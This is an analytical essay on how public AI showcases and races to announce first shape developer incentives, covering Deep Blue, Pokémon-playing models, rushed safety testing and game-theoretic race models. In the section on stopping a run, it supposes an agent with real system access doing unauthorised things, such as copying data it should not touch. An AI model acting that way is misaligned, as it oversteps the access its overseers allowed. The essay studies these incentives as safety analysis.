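Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and played a quiet move that strengthened its position. Kasparov did not believe a computer would play like that, and hinted that a human had intervened. He compared the move to the "hand of God" goal that the footballer Diego Maradona scored with his hand in 1986. Kasparov asked for the computer's logs, which IBM refused to provide but later published online.

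Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov wanted a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine. Twenty years later, Kasparov wrote in his book *Deep Thinking* that he no longer believed Deep Blue had cheated.

The help that the rules did allow may have mattered more. Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters on IBM's team, told the magazine New in Chess in 2009 that the team had added a knight sacrifice to the program's prepared openings on the morning of the final game. Kasparov happened to choose the line in which it worked, and lost in 19 moves. This was fair, since human players are also allowed to prepare with coaches between games. But most people who heard about the result credited the computer alone, as they later did with Gemini.

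IBM's refusal of a rematch fits the theory of rank-order tournaments. Deep Blue had won two games and Kasparov one, with three draws. If they had been equally strong, Deep Blue would still have had an even chance of winning at least two of the three decisive games, so the match gave little evidence about which was better. A rematch would have given more, but IBM already had the publicity for being first, and another match could hardly have added to it and might have reduced it.

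### When hidden help pays

Economists have studied similar problems in other contests. Aleksander Berentsen's *The Economics of Doping* (2002) models two athletes who each decide whether to take a banned drug, and Scott Gilpatric's *Cheating in Contests* (2011) adds cheating and inspections to a rank-order tournament. Neither paper is about AI, but a simple example with invented numbers shows how their reasoning would apply to a showcase that bans human help during a run.

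Suppose that two equal labs compete for a prize of 100. Secret help would raise one lab's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and if inspectors catch the lab, it loses the prize. An honest lab can expect 50. If q is the chance of detection, a lab that uses secret help can expect 70(1 − q). Honesty pays better if

70(1 − q) < 50, or q > 2/7,

which is about 29%. If the lab also has to pay a fine of 50 whenever inspectors catch it, the condition becomes

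70(1 − q) − 50q < 50, or q > 1/6,

which is about 17%.

Without a fine, the size of the prize doesn't affect the chance of detection needed to deter a lab from helping its system, because a larger prize raises the lab's potential gain and loss in the same proportion. With a fixed fine, a larger prize raises the chance needed. If the prize rises to 1,000 and the fine stays at 50, that chance climbs back to about 27%. A fine large enough for a small competition will therefore do little in a famous one.

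Organisers can save money by inspecting only the winner. A cheating lab is then fined only if it wins, so the chance of detecting a cheating winner has to exceed 19% instead of 17%. Berentsen likewise proposed doping penalties that depend on where an athlete finishes.

A lab's best choice also depends on whether it thinks its rival is cheating. Against a rival that uses secret help, a lab wins only 30% of the time if it is honest, but 50% if it cheats too. Without a fine, honesty is then the better choice only if the chance of detection exceeds 40%, assuming that nobody receives a prize that the winner forfeits. At a 35% chance of detection, each lab would stay honest if it expected the other to be honest, and cheat otherwise. Giving the forfeited prize to an honest rival would lower the threshold from 40% to about 24%. Sports organisations can reassign medals this way, but publicity is much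 harder to reassign.

A lab may also keep much of the publicity from a showcase even after people discover that it helped its system. If a lab loses only half the value of the prize when inspectors catch it, it has reason to stay honest against an honest rival only when the chance of detection is at least 57%.

Few showcases come close to that. Viewers of a livestream can see the game and often the model's reasoning, but they may not see everything the developer has told the model. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a description of that stream on a personal website, notes that the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, had apparently never appeared on screen. Full logs would make inspection much easier. The blogger who tested Fable 5 published every frame the model saw.

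The Pokémon streams had no rule against help, and Zhang described his in public, so the help doesn't mean that the developers cheated. The model applies only when developers help in secret and the audience would think less of the result if it knew about the help.

### Is a harness cheating?

Developers defend harnesses on two main grounds. One is that a harness only makes up for what models cannot yet perceive or remember. Zhang argued that people naturally build a map in their heads as they play, and that giving Gemini a map of the places it had explored compensated for its inability to do this.

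This is a reasonable defence if the purpose is to test planning rather than eyesight. But it is often hard to tell which of the two a model lacks. Claude's failure to solve the boulder puzzles in Victory Road seemed to come from poor vision, but one reader of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* argued that the cause was largely poor reasoning, because Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the odd-looking tile and then dismissed it as decoration. A tool that labelled the switches would have fixed both problems, and viewers would not have learned about the reasoning problem.

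The other defence is that real products have harnesses too. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code, its programming product, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Customers who buy such a product care how well the combination works, so testing the bare model would tell them little.

That argument is strong when the harness in the showcase is the one that customers get. It is weaker for the Pokémon harnesses, since Gemini's paying customers don't get a tool for boulder puzzles. It does not apply to live changes, because a company that uses an agent to process invoices won't have an engineer watching it and rewriting its instructions whenever it gets stuck.

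The dispute may matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared simple and complex harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks. Complex harnesses raised weaker models' scores by up to 13.6 percentage points. The gains were generally smaller for stronger models, although they did not shrink steadily in every model family. The shift from Gemini's elaborate harness in 2025 to Fable 5's screenshots in 2026 fits this pattern. However, developers can always choose a harder task on which the newest models need help again.

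### Stopping a run that goes wrong

Someone who can intervene to help a system can usually also stop it. A contest may make developers less willing to stop a system. This is an inference from their incentives, since none of the studies of Pokémon runs or other contests measured it.

Suppose a lab is demonstrating an agent with access to real computer systems, and an engineer notices it doing something nobody authorised. As in the earlier example of a gamble, continuing the run carries a 5% chance of a loss of 1,000, of which 333 would fall on the lab, so the lab's expected loss is about 17. In a private test, stopping might waste work worth 5, so the lab would stop. In a showcase with a prize gap of 100 and a 40% chance of winning, stopping would also give up expected winnings of 40. The lab would then lose 45 by stopping, so it would carry on.

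Carrying on is the wrong choice for everyone else, because society's expected loss is 50. If the lab stops, another lab wins the prize, so society loses only the work worth 5.

The lab with the best chance of winning has the most to lose by stopping. A lab with an 80% chance would give up 85 in total, while a lab with only a 5% chance would give up 10 and would therefore stop. The earlier result about gambles was the reverse, because they appeal to labs that are slightly behind and not to the leader. A contest could therefore make leading labs too reluctant to end a risky run, as well as making trailing labs too willing to start one.

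A live audience could have the opposite effect, because an accident in front of thousands of viewers would hurt the lab's reputation more than one in a private test. In the example, the lab with a 40% chance of winning would stop if it expected to lose more than 900 from an accident instead of 333. This argument may well hold for a spectacular accident, but it holds less well for one that viewers would not notice, such as an agent copying data it should not have touched.

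Rules against human help can make the problem worse. Under Zhang's rules for the second run, fixing a limitation that blocked all progress meant starting over, and he expected it might take weeks before he considered Gemini truly stuck. In Pokémon, this rule keeps the test fair and harms nobody. But if the same rule applied to an agent with access to real systems, an engineer could lose hundreds of hours of progress by pausing the run to investigate a warning sign, and so would have good reason to delay.

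Developers may also patch a system and carry on when they should stop and investigate. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, gives an ordinary example. It considers adding a "Navigation Claude" to give the main model directions, partly to avoid spending about $1,500 on the 50,000 steps that one cave might take. That would have been sensible in a private experiment with a children's game. A lab in a public contest would have a stronger reason to choose the quick fix, and a fix that gets an agent moving again may leave the cause of its bad behaviour in place.

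## Racing to announce first, and what it does to testing

A lab that waits to announce a result has more time to check it, improve it and test the system for dangerous behaviour, but a rival may announce the same thing first. Economists use the word pre-emption for moving early to prevent this.

### How a rival brings the date forward

Suppose a lab has a working system today. Announcing it now would be worth 60. Further work would make the announcement more valuable for the first four weeks and add nothing after that.

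| Weeks of further work | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of announcing first | 60 | 76 | 88 | 96 | 100 |

A lab with no rival would wait four weeks before announcing. Now suppose a rival has a 30% chance of announcing in any given week, and coming second halves the value of the announcement. After two weeks, the lab has a 49% chance of still being first. Announcing then is worth 88 if the lab is first and 44 if it is second, so the expected value is 0.49 × 88 + 0.51 × 44, or about 66. If the lab waits the full four weeks, the expected value is only 62.

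| Weekly chance that a rival announces | Best time to wait | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 weeks | 100 |
| 10% | 3 weeks | 83 |
| 30% | 2 weeks | 66 |
| 40% | 1 week | 61 |
| 50% | none | 60 |

Labs racing to announce first have less reason to do safety testing than other work, because the testing may add nothing to the value of the announcement. In this example, a lab loses nothing by spending an extra week on safety testing if it has no rival. It loses about 3.5 if the weekly chance of a rival announcing first is 10%, and about 6.5 if the chance is 30%.

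A real rival makes the same calculation. If two labs have systems ready and both plan to announce in week four, each has an even chance of getting the credit and can expect 75. Either would do better to announce in week three, which is worth 96. The other would then prefer week two, and so on until one of them announces today and gets 60. The other lab is then better off finishing its four weeks and coming second, which is worth 50.

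In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analysed this problem for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. They showed that with two firms, the threat of pre-emption removes the advantage of going first, because each firm keeps choosing an earlier date until the leader earns no more than the follower. The leader in the example keeps an advantage of 10 only because it can't announce a system before it has one.

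They also found that both firms can still hold out for the best date if going first is worth only slightly more than going second. But even a small bonus for being first can start a race. In the example, second place would have to be worth more than 92% of first place for neither lab to want to jump ahead by a week. If labs could jump ahead by a single day, the figure would be almost 99%.

Labs often don't know whether a rival has a result. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who make breakthroughs in private and then choose how long to develop them before publishing. In the model, the more capable of two researchers waits longer. By analogy, the weaker lab is more likely to announce something half-finished.

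### What racing did to structural biology

The best measurements of how pre-emption affects quality come from biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. It also records when teams made progress, so Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, could identify teams working on the same protein at the same time.

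They estimated each protein's scientific potential by using facts known before the project began to predict how many citations its structure would get. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

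Adjusting for complexity made little difference to the estimates, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise simply because important proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, whose government-funded scientists are meant to cover many kinds of protein and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups than in others, whereas it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty were the explanation.

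A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed to researchers in several fields. Those who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

The races had this effect even though losing one was not a disaster. In an earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that winners got more of the attention but not all of it, and that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. There is only weak evidence that AI labs gain much from being exactly first, but if they behave like scientists, a moderate gap in rewards is enough to make them hurry.

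Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. But improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, though the range is wider under other assumptions about the cost of an experiment.

The finding about quality checks probably applies best to AI, since it came from several fields and concerns a choice that labs also face. The reassuring finding about later repairs applies less well, because a poorly tested AI system can harm people before the developer fixes it, while a poor protein structure does little damage before someone improves it. But AI companies risk losing customers and being sued, which gives them a reason to be careful that biologists mostly lack.

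### Go and poker

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none in October 2015. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper. Facebook was also working on Go, and shortly before the announcement its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted that his researchers were "getting close". Gizmodo dated his post to the day before. HAL 90210 (2016), in *No Go*, a column in the Guardian, put it ten hours before the announcement, which would have been around midnight in California.

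Zuckerberg linked to a new version of a paper that Facebook's researchers had first posted in November. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016) reported that Facebook may have heard about DeepMind's news and rushed the update out with typos in it. This is hearsay, but it would fit the model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which the stronger team waits and the weaker one hurries. Facebook's program had come third in a competition among Go programs and was nowhere near beating a professional. DeepMind may also have waited partly because *Nature* asks its authors not to publicise their results before publication.

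Two university teams' poker milestones came even closer together. DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, played about 45,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em (a two-player game without betting limits) against 33 professionals between 7 November and 12 December 2016. Its developers posted their paper on 6 January 2017. Five days later, Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, began a 20-day, 120,000-hand match against four leading specialists in the game, which it won.

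The DeepStack team produced a paper less than four weeks after the last hand, over Christmas. The coming match may have hurried them, but we can't tell from the dates alone. Both teams could claim a first, DeepStack as the first program to beat professionals at this kind of poker and Libratus as the first to beat top specialists. When two teams can each claim a first, they lose less by coming second and have less reason to hurry.

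### The mathematical olympiad of 2025

Noam Brown, one of the two researchers behind Libratus, was at OpenAI by the time of a better-documented dispute about timing. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The organisers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its own.

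OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July, and Google followed on Monday 21 July. Harmonic, another AI company, said the organisers had asked participating companies to wait until 28 July. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, Google had prepared its announcement for that date and brought it forward after OpenAI's.

People disagree about what the organisers had asked of OpenAI. Brown said that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it did. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* found that some people put the delay required of formal participants at a week and others at ten days. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in a post that Willison quoted that his company had held back out of respect for the organisers' request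 and the students, and had then received permission to publish. OpenAI may well have broken no promise, since it had not formally taken part, but a request to wait does little good if it binds only the companies that signed up.

OpenAI's announcement brought Google's forward by a week, as the theory of pre-emption would predict. The damage to quality was small because the organisers had already certified Google's score and OpenAI published its model's solutions for anyone to check. The students lost some of the attention that the delay was meant to protect.

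OpenAI also said that it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for many months. A lab can therefore announce a result first and keep testing the system before releasing it. Racing to announce first threatens safety testing mainly when the lab releases the system at the same time.

### Results that are quick to check

Racing does the least harm when more time would not improve the result. RSA encryption is secure because nobody knows a fast way to find the two prime factors of a very large number, and researchers test its strength by trying to factor a published list of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored a challenge number of 862 bits. On 19 September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor one of 896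 bits.

The second computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is equivalent to running about 1,100 GPUs around the clock. If the ten days ended on 19 September, the computation began about six days after Lu's announcement. Weis may have been responding to Lu, or he may have been preparing for weeks. Haste could not have made the result less reliable, because *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two factors and anyone can multiply them to check it.

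Mathematical proofs take much less time to check now that labs often publish them with a version written for Lean, a program that verifies every step. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) puts the gap at about four hours and uses the date in Beijing, 24 November.

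Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with Lean versions and used similar methods. The proofs show that certain computations need more steps than any polynomial allows, and Anthropic's gives the stronger bound. OpenAI had presumably done most of its work before Anthropic published. It may have released its proof that day because Anthropic had released one, or it may have planned to publish then anyway.

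OpenAI lost some of the credit by announcing four hours after Anthropic. The next day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) and discussed only Anthropic's proof. A month earlier, OpenAI had been first to announce a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and Anthropic released its own paper later. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, mentioned both but explained OpenAI's result.

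Once Lean has verified a proof, weeks of further checking would do little to make it more reliable, so announcing it immediately adds little risk of error. Some researchers wait for Lean to finish before they announce. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had released three related results from his work with Levent Alpöge. According to Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Buckmaster held back a fourth because its Lean verification was incomplete.

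That episode also led to a dispute about credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had developed some of their work with OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and said that this work might have influenced OpenAI's solution. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denied any connection. Voss (2026) reported in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that on 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter accusing AI labs of putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding.

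The charge about verification doesn't fit the Navier–Stokes result well, because OpenAI had written its proof in Lean, which can check proofs. But Lean can't trace where a proof's ideas came from, so it doesn't settle attribution. In the essay *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an unnamed Belgian researcher objected that the manuscript listed OpenAI as its only author. Readers therefore could not separate the contributions of the company's staff from those of its AI agents.

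The charge about verification applies better to OpenAI's mass release of 6 October 2026, which covered 372 open problems. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew 3 proofs and repaired 14 others within four days, and adds that such repairs are normal in research mathematics. The release might have had fewer errors if OpenAI had waited, but a withdrawn proof harms few people.

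Safety testing has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Testers can look for dangerous behaviour and fail to find it, but they can't verify that a large model will never do anything harmful. Another week of testing may always turn up something new, so a lab that launches a model early gives up more than one that publishes a finished proof.

### GPT-4o and a rival's event

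OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference and draw attention away from it, and that staff had nine days to run more extensive tests than originally planned. An analysis finished after the launch reportedly found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. The company's safety report, published on 8 August, rated this risk as medium, a level at which OpenAI's policy allowed release.

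This is the strongest direct evidence that the timing of a showcase reduced safety testing. It relies on anonymous employees, and the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people. But the account is specific, and OpenAI disputed its conclusion more than its dates.

A lab faces stronger pressure when it knows the date of a rival's event than when the rival's timing is uncertain, as in the numerical example. If a lab knows that its rival will announce at the end of week two, its best choice is to announce just before, for a value of about 88. Waiting until week four would bring only 50. Google likewise announced Bard one day before Microsoft's event in February 2023. A fixed date need not shorten testing if the lab starts early enough, but it can when someone chooses the date before knowing how long the tests will take.

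It is hard to establish whether the shorter tests led to harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to launch before Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. Even if the tests were rushed, longer ones might not have caught the behaviour at issue, because the reported tests dealt with catastrophic risks.

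### Haste without an event

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, where it used to give them several months. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition and the company's wish to release models quickly.

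OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. A program can run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much a lab has tested. But automation helps less with failures that nobody has thought to test for, which testers often find only after working with a model for some time.

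The report also said that some tests used earlier versions of a model rather than the final one. OpenAI responded that these versions were basically identical to the one it released. That may be true, but outsiders could not check it, and the final rounds of training can change how a model behaves.

These shorter tests look like the result of ordinary commercial haste, not of a rival's conference. Labs would hurry even if nobody livestreamed a game or published a ranking. A showcase can add to this haste, but the Financial Times's account doesn't separate its effect from that of customers and revenue.

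Labs usually publish a model card or system card, a document that describes a model and the tests it went through. In several cases in 2025, labs published this document well after releasing the model, or not at all.

| Model | Release | Safety documentation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Google said the release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
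| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

A missing document doesn't mean a lab skipped the tests. Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety and had people try to make it misbehave. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1 is also somewhat reasonable, because the company already had more capable models. Calling Gemini "experimental" is a weaker excuse for the missing document, since the public could use the model from the first day.

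Two of these companies published their capability results on time. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place on LMArena on the day of release, and xAI presented Grok 4's benchmark scores in a livestream. The public could rank both models by ability three to six weeks before it could read about their safety. Holmström and Milgrom's argument about unmeasured work would predict that order.

### Labs that waited

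Competition doesn't always decide whether a lab releases a model, and closely matched labs can make opposite choices about similarly dangerous systems. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute judged to be the world's most capable model on individual cyberattack tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* noted that Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, which seemed slightly better still at carrying out attacks.

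Anthropic may have lost sales by holding Mythos back, but it lost little prestige, because people already knew how capable the model was. Like the olympiad announcements, this case suggests that a lab finds it easier to delay a release when it can get public credit for a model without releasing it.

Later that year, Anthropic also delayed announcing that its models had found theoretical weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A new review group discussed the findings at a closed meeting at MIT in November 2026, before the company made them public, according to a news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. Publishing first would have won attention, but it might also have helped attackers. Anthropic may have found it easier to wait if it thought nobody else was close to the same result.

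## What models of AI races say about safety and about knowing a rival's position

Anthropic may have found it easier to delay its encryption findings if it thought no rival was close to matching them. Labs' beliefs about each other's progress could also affect how careful they are in the larger race to build advanced AI, and public showcases are one source of those beliefs. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this race, but none includes a showcase, so their implications for showcases have to be inferred.

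### A race that the best performer always wins

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. A team's performance depends on its skill, and it can perform better by giving up some safety. The best-performing team always wins, and only the winner's safety determines whether the AI causes a disaster, which would hurt everyone equally. In this model, extra teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other.

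A case with two teams shows why. Safety, s, is the probability that the winner's technology works without a disaster. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory 1 − η. Here η is enmity, which is also the prize gap, the difference in value between winning safely and a rival doing so.

Suppose both teams know that team A leads team B in ability by Δ. A victory with safety s_B is worth s_B to team B, while letting team A win is worth (1 − η)s_A. Team B is therefore willing to cut its safety until s_B = (1 − η)s_A. To stay just ahead, team A can keep only Δ more safety than team B, so s_A = Δ + s_B. Solving the two equations gives

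s_A = Δ/η and s_B = (1 − η)Δ/η.

If the lead is at least η, team A can keep full safety and still win. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

| Team A's lead | Team A's safety | Team B's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 1% | 89% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 100% | 10% | 0% |

Team A wins in every row, so team B's recklessness never causes the disaster directly. The danger comes from team A giving up safety to stay ahead. A smaller prize gap reduces the pressure to do so. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, team A's safety is 20% instead of 11%.

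If team A did not know that team B was close, it might cut safety less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives formulas for comparing the two cases. Suppose each team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, and enmity is again 0.9.

| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% |
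| Only their own ability | 13% |
| Both abilities | 27% |

A team that knows only its own ability x chooses a safety level of x/1.9, or full safety if x is above 1.9. Two teams with abilities of 2.5 and 2.4 would both choose full safety, because each expects to be well ahead. If they learned how close they were, the leader would cut its safety to 11%.

Knowing a rival's ability can also make a race safer. Suppose two teams have abilities of 1.0 and 0.1. The better team would choose a safety of 53% if it knew only its own ability, but 100% if it knew how far behind its rival was. Whether this knowledge makes races safer or more dangerous on average depends partly on how much abilities vary. If they range only from 0 to 1, the average chance of disaster falls from 65% when each team knows only its own ability to 63% when each also knows its rival's.

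### What changes when luck helps decide the winner

In real research, a slightly better team doesn't always finish first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore made the chance of winning depend gradually on performance. If k_A and k_B are the two teams' performance levels, team A wins with probability

e^(m·k_A) / (e^(m·k_A) + e^(m·k_B)),

where m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 2, a team that gives up a tenth of its safety against an otherwise equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. At m = 5 the chance rises to 62%, and at m = 10 to 73%. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the limit in which m is infinite.

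When two teams are equal and know it, each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. The lower row of this table shows the numerical solution for a team with a lead of 1, again with an enmity of 0.9.

| Team A's lead | Chance of disaster, m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

Greater decisiveness makes a close race much more dangerous but makes little difference when one team is far ahead. Most of the remaining danger in the lower row comes from the trailing team, which gives up more safety than the leader and occasionally wins by luck.

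Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared races in which teams know only their own ability with races in which they know both teams' abilities. In their simulations, with abilities from 0 to 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge made races safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. As a race becomes less decisive, closely matched teams gain less by cutting safety, so teams that know they are close raise their safety quickly, while teams that know only their own ability change their behaviour less. In every case, races were at least as safe when teams did not know even their own ability as when they did.

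Whether public information makes the AI race safer thus depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Many OpenRouter customers use several providers, which suggests that being slightly ahead does not win the whole market. But a lab may believe that the first company to automate its own research will gain a permanent lead. It would then act as if the race were very decisive, even if customers can easily switch today.

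The results so far assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. In practice, the lab that comes second also has a powerful system. If both teams' safety counts equally, each team bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both cut back further on safety. For two evenly matched teams at m = 5, the chance of disaster rises from 56% to 76%.

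### What a showcase might reveal

Suppose two labs know only their own abilities until a showcase reveals how they compare. If one lab is far ahead, these models suggest that it has room to be careful and that the race becomes safer. If the two are nearly level, both may cut safety. When the race is highly decisive, that harm is more likely to outweigh the benefit of knowing their relative positions. Raman and colleagues found that the top of Arena has become crowded, so accurate rankings would probably reveal many narrow leads now.

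Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their theory with Cold War races, one of which began with a public showcase, the Soviet launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and made speed a priority only after the launch. It put up its own satellite in January 1958. This fits their prediction for two close rivals that can see each other's position.

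In the missile race of the same years, the Soviet Union exaggerated its lead without proof. Its premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The American air force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took the risky course because it believed it was behind but could not see its rival's true position.

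These cases only illustrate the theory, because the researchers chose them knowing how they had turned out. The United States may also have wanted a large missile force regardless of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Still, a lab's vague claim to have the best model is more like Khrushchev's boast than like Sputnik, which anyone with a suitable radio could confirm was in orbit.

Most AI showcases fall somewhere between the two. Viewers of the Pokémon streams could verify how many badges each model had, but not how much of the difference came from the harness. Best-of-N selection could be especially harmful, because a trailing lab that publishes only its best result makes its rival's lead look smaller than it is. If the rival believes the result, it may cut back on safety to defend a lead that wasn't threatened. However, labs may know more about each other than the public does, so a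 rival may learn nothing new from a showcase that surprises journalists.

### Learning the score halfway through

Showcases also affect a race by letting labs learn their position while they can still change their effort. Suppose the earlier tournament between two equal labs, with a prize gap of 10, has two halves. In each half, luck gives the score difference a standard deviation of 2. After the first half, both labs must decide how hard to work in the second.

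If the two competitors can see the score, the discouragement effect applies, so both work hardest when they are level and ease off when one is well ahead. Averaged over all the leads that luck might have produced, their effort is 1.4, the same effort each makes when they can't see the score. In this example, feedback doesn't change average effort, but it concentrates effort in the closest contests.

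The averages match because the example assumes that the marginal cost of effort rises in a straight line. Masaki Aoyagi's *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (2010) showed more generally that hiding the score produces more effort on average if marginal cost rises more and more steeply, while showing it produces more if marginal cost rises less and less steeply. Florian Ederer's *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* (2010) considered contestants who are unsure of their own ability, and who therefore also learn something from an interim score about how much further effort will achieve.

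An uneven distribution of effort can affect safety even when average effort stays the same. The first few hours engineers take from testing may do little damage, but taking the last few may remove the only check on a serious fault. If damage grows with the square of effort, showing the score raises the expected damage in the example by about 15%. Real leaderboards may also raise total effort, as they did in the Kaggle contests.

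### When a warning hurries a rival

A lab can reveal its progress even when it is trying to prevent harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic was warning other companies to fix their software, but it also told rivals that it had a model that could find the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

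*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verified evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Labs with such evidence are more likely to be advanced, so a warning may persuade a rival to speed up. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this and stay silent more often. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it would if every lab had to publish.

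Suppose 60% of labs that discover a danger are advanced, and a rival wants to speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the lab is advanced. Publishing a warning is worth 4 to a lab, minus an amount that varies from lab to lab. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2. If the rival sped up after every warning, all the advanced labs would stay silent, so it would be responding only to labs that didn't justify speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of the warnings, and just enough advanced labs publish that a warning has a 50% chance of coming from one.

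Now suppose a government pays labs to publish warnings, raising the value of publishing one from 4 to 6. Labs publish 50% more warnings, but the rival speeds up after three-quarters of them instead of half. The share of warnings that come from advanced labs stays at 50%, so an observer who tracked only that share would not notice that the race had sped up.

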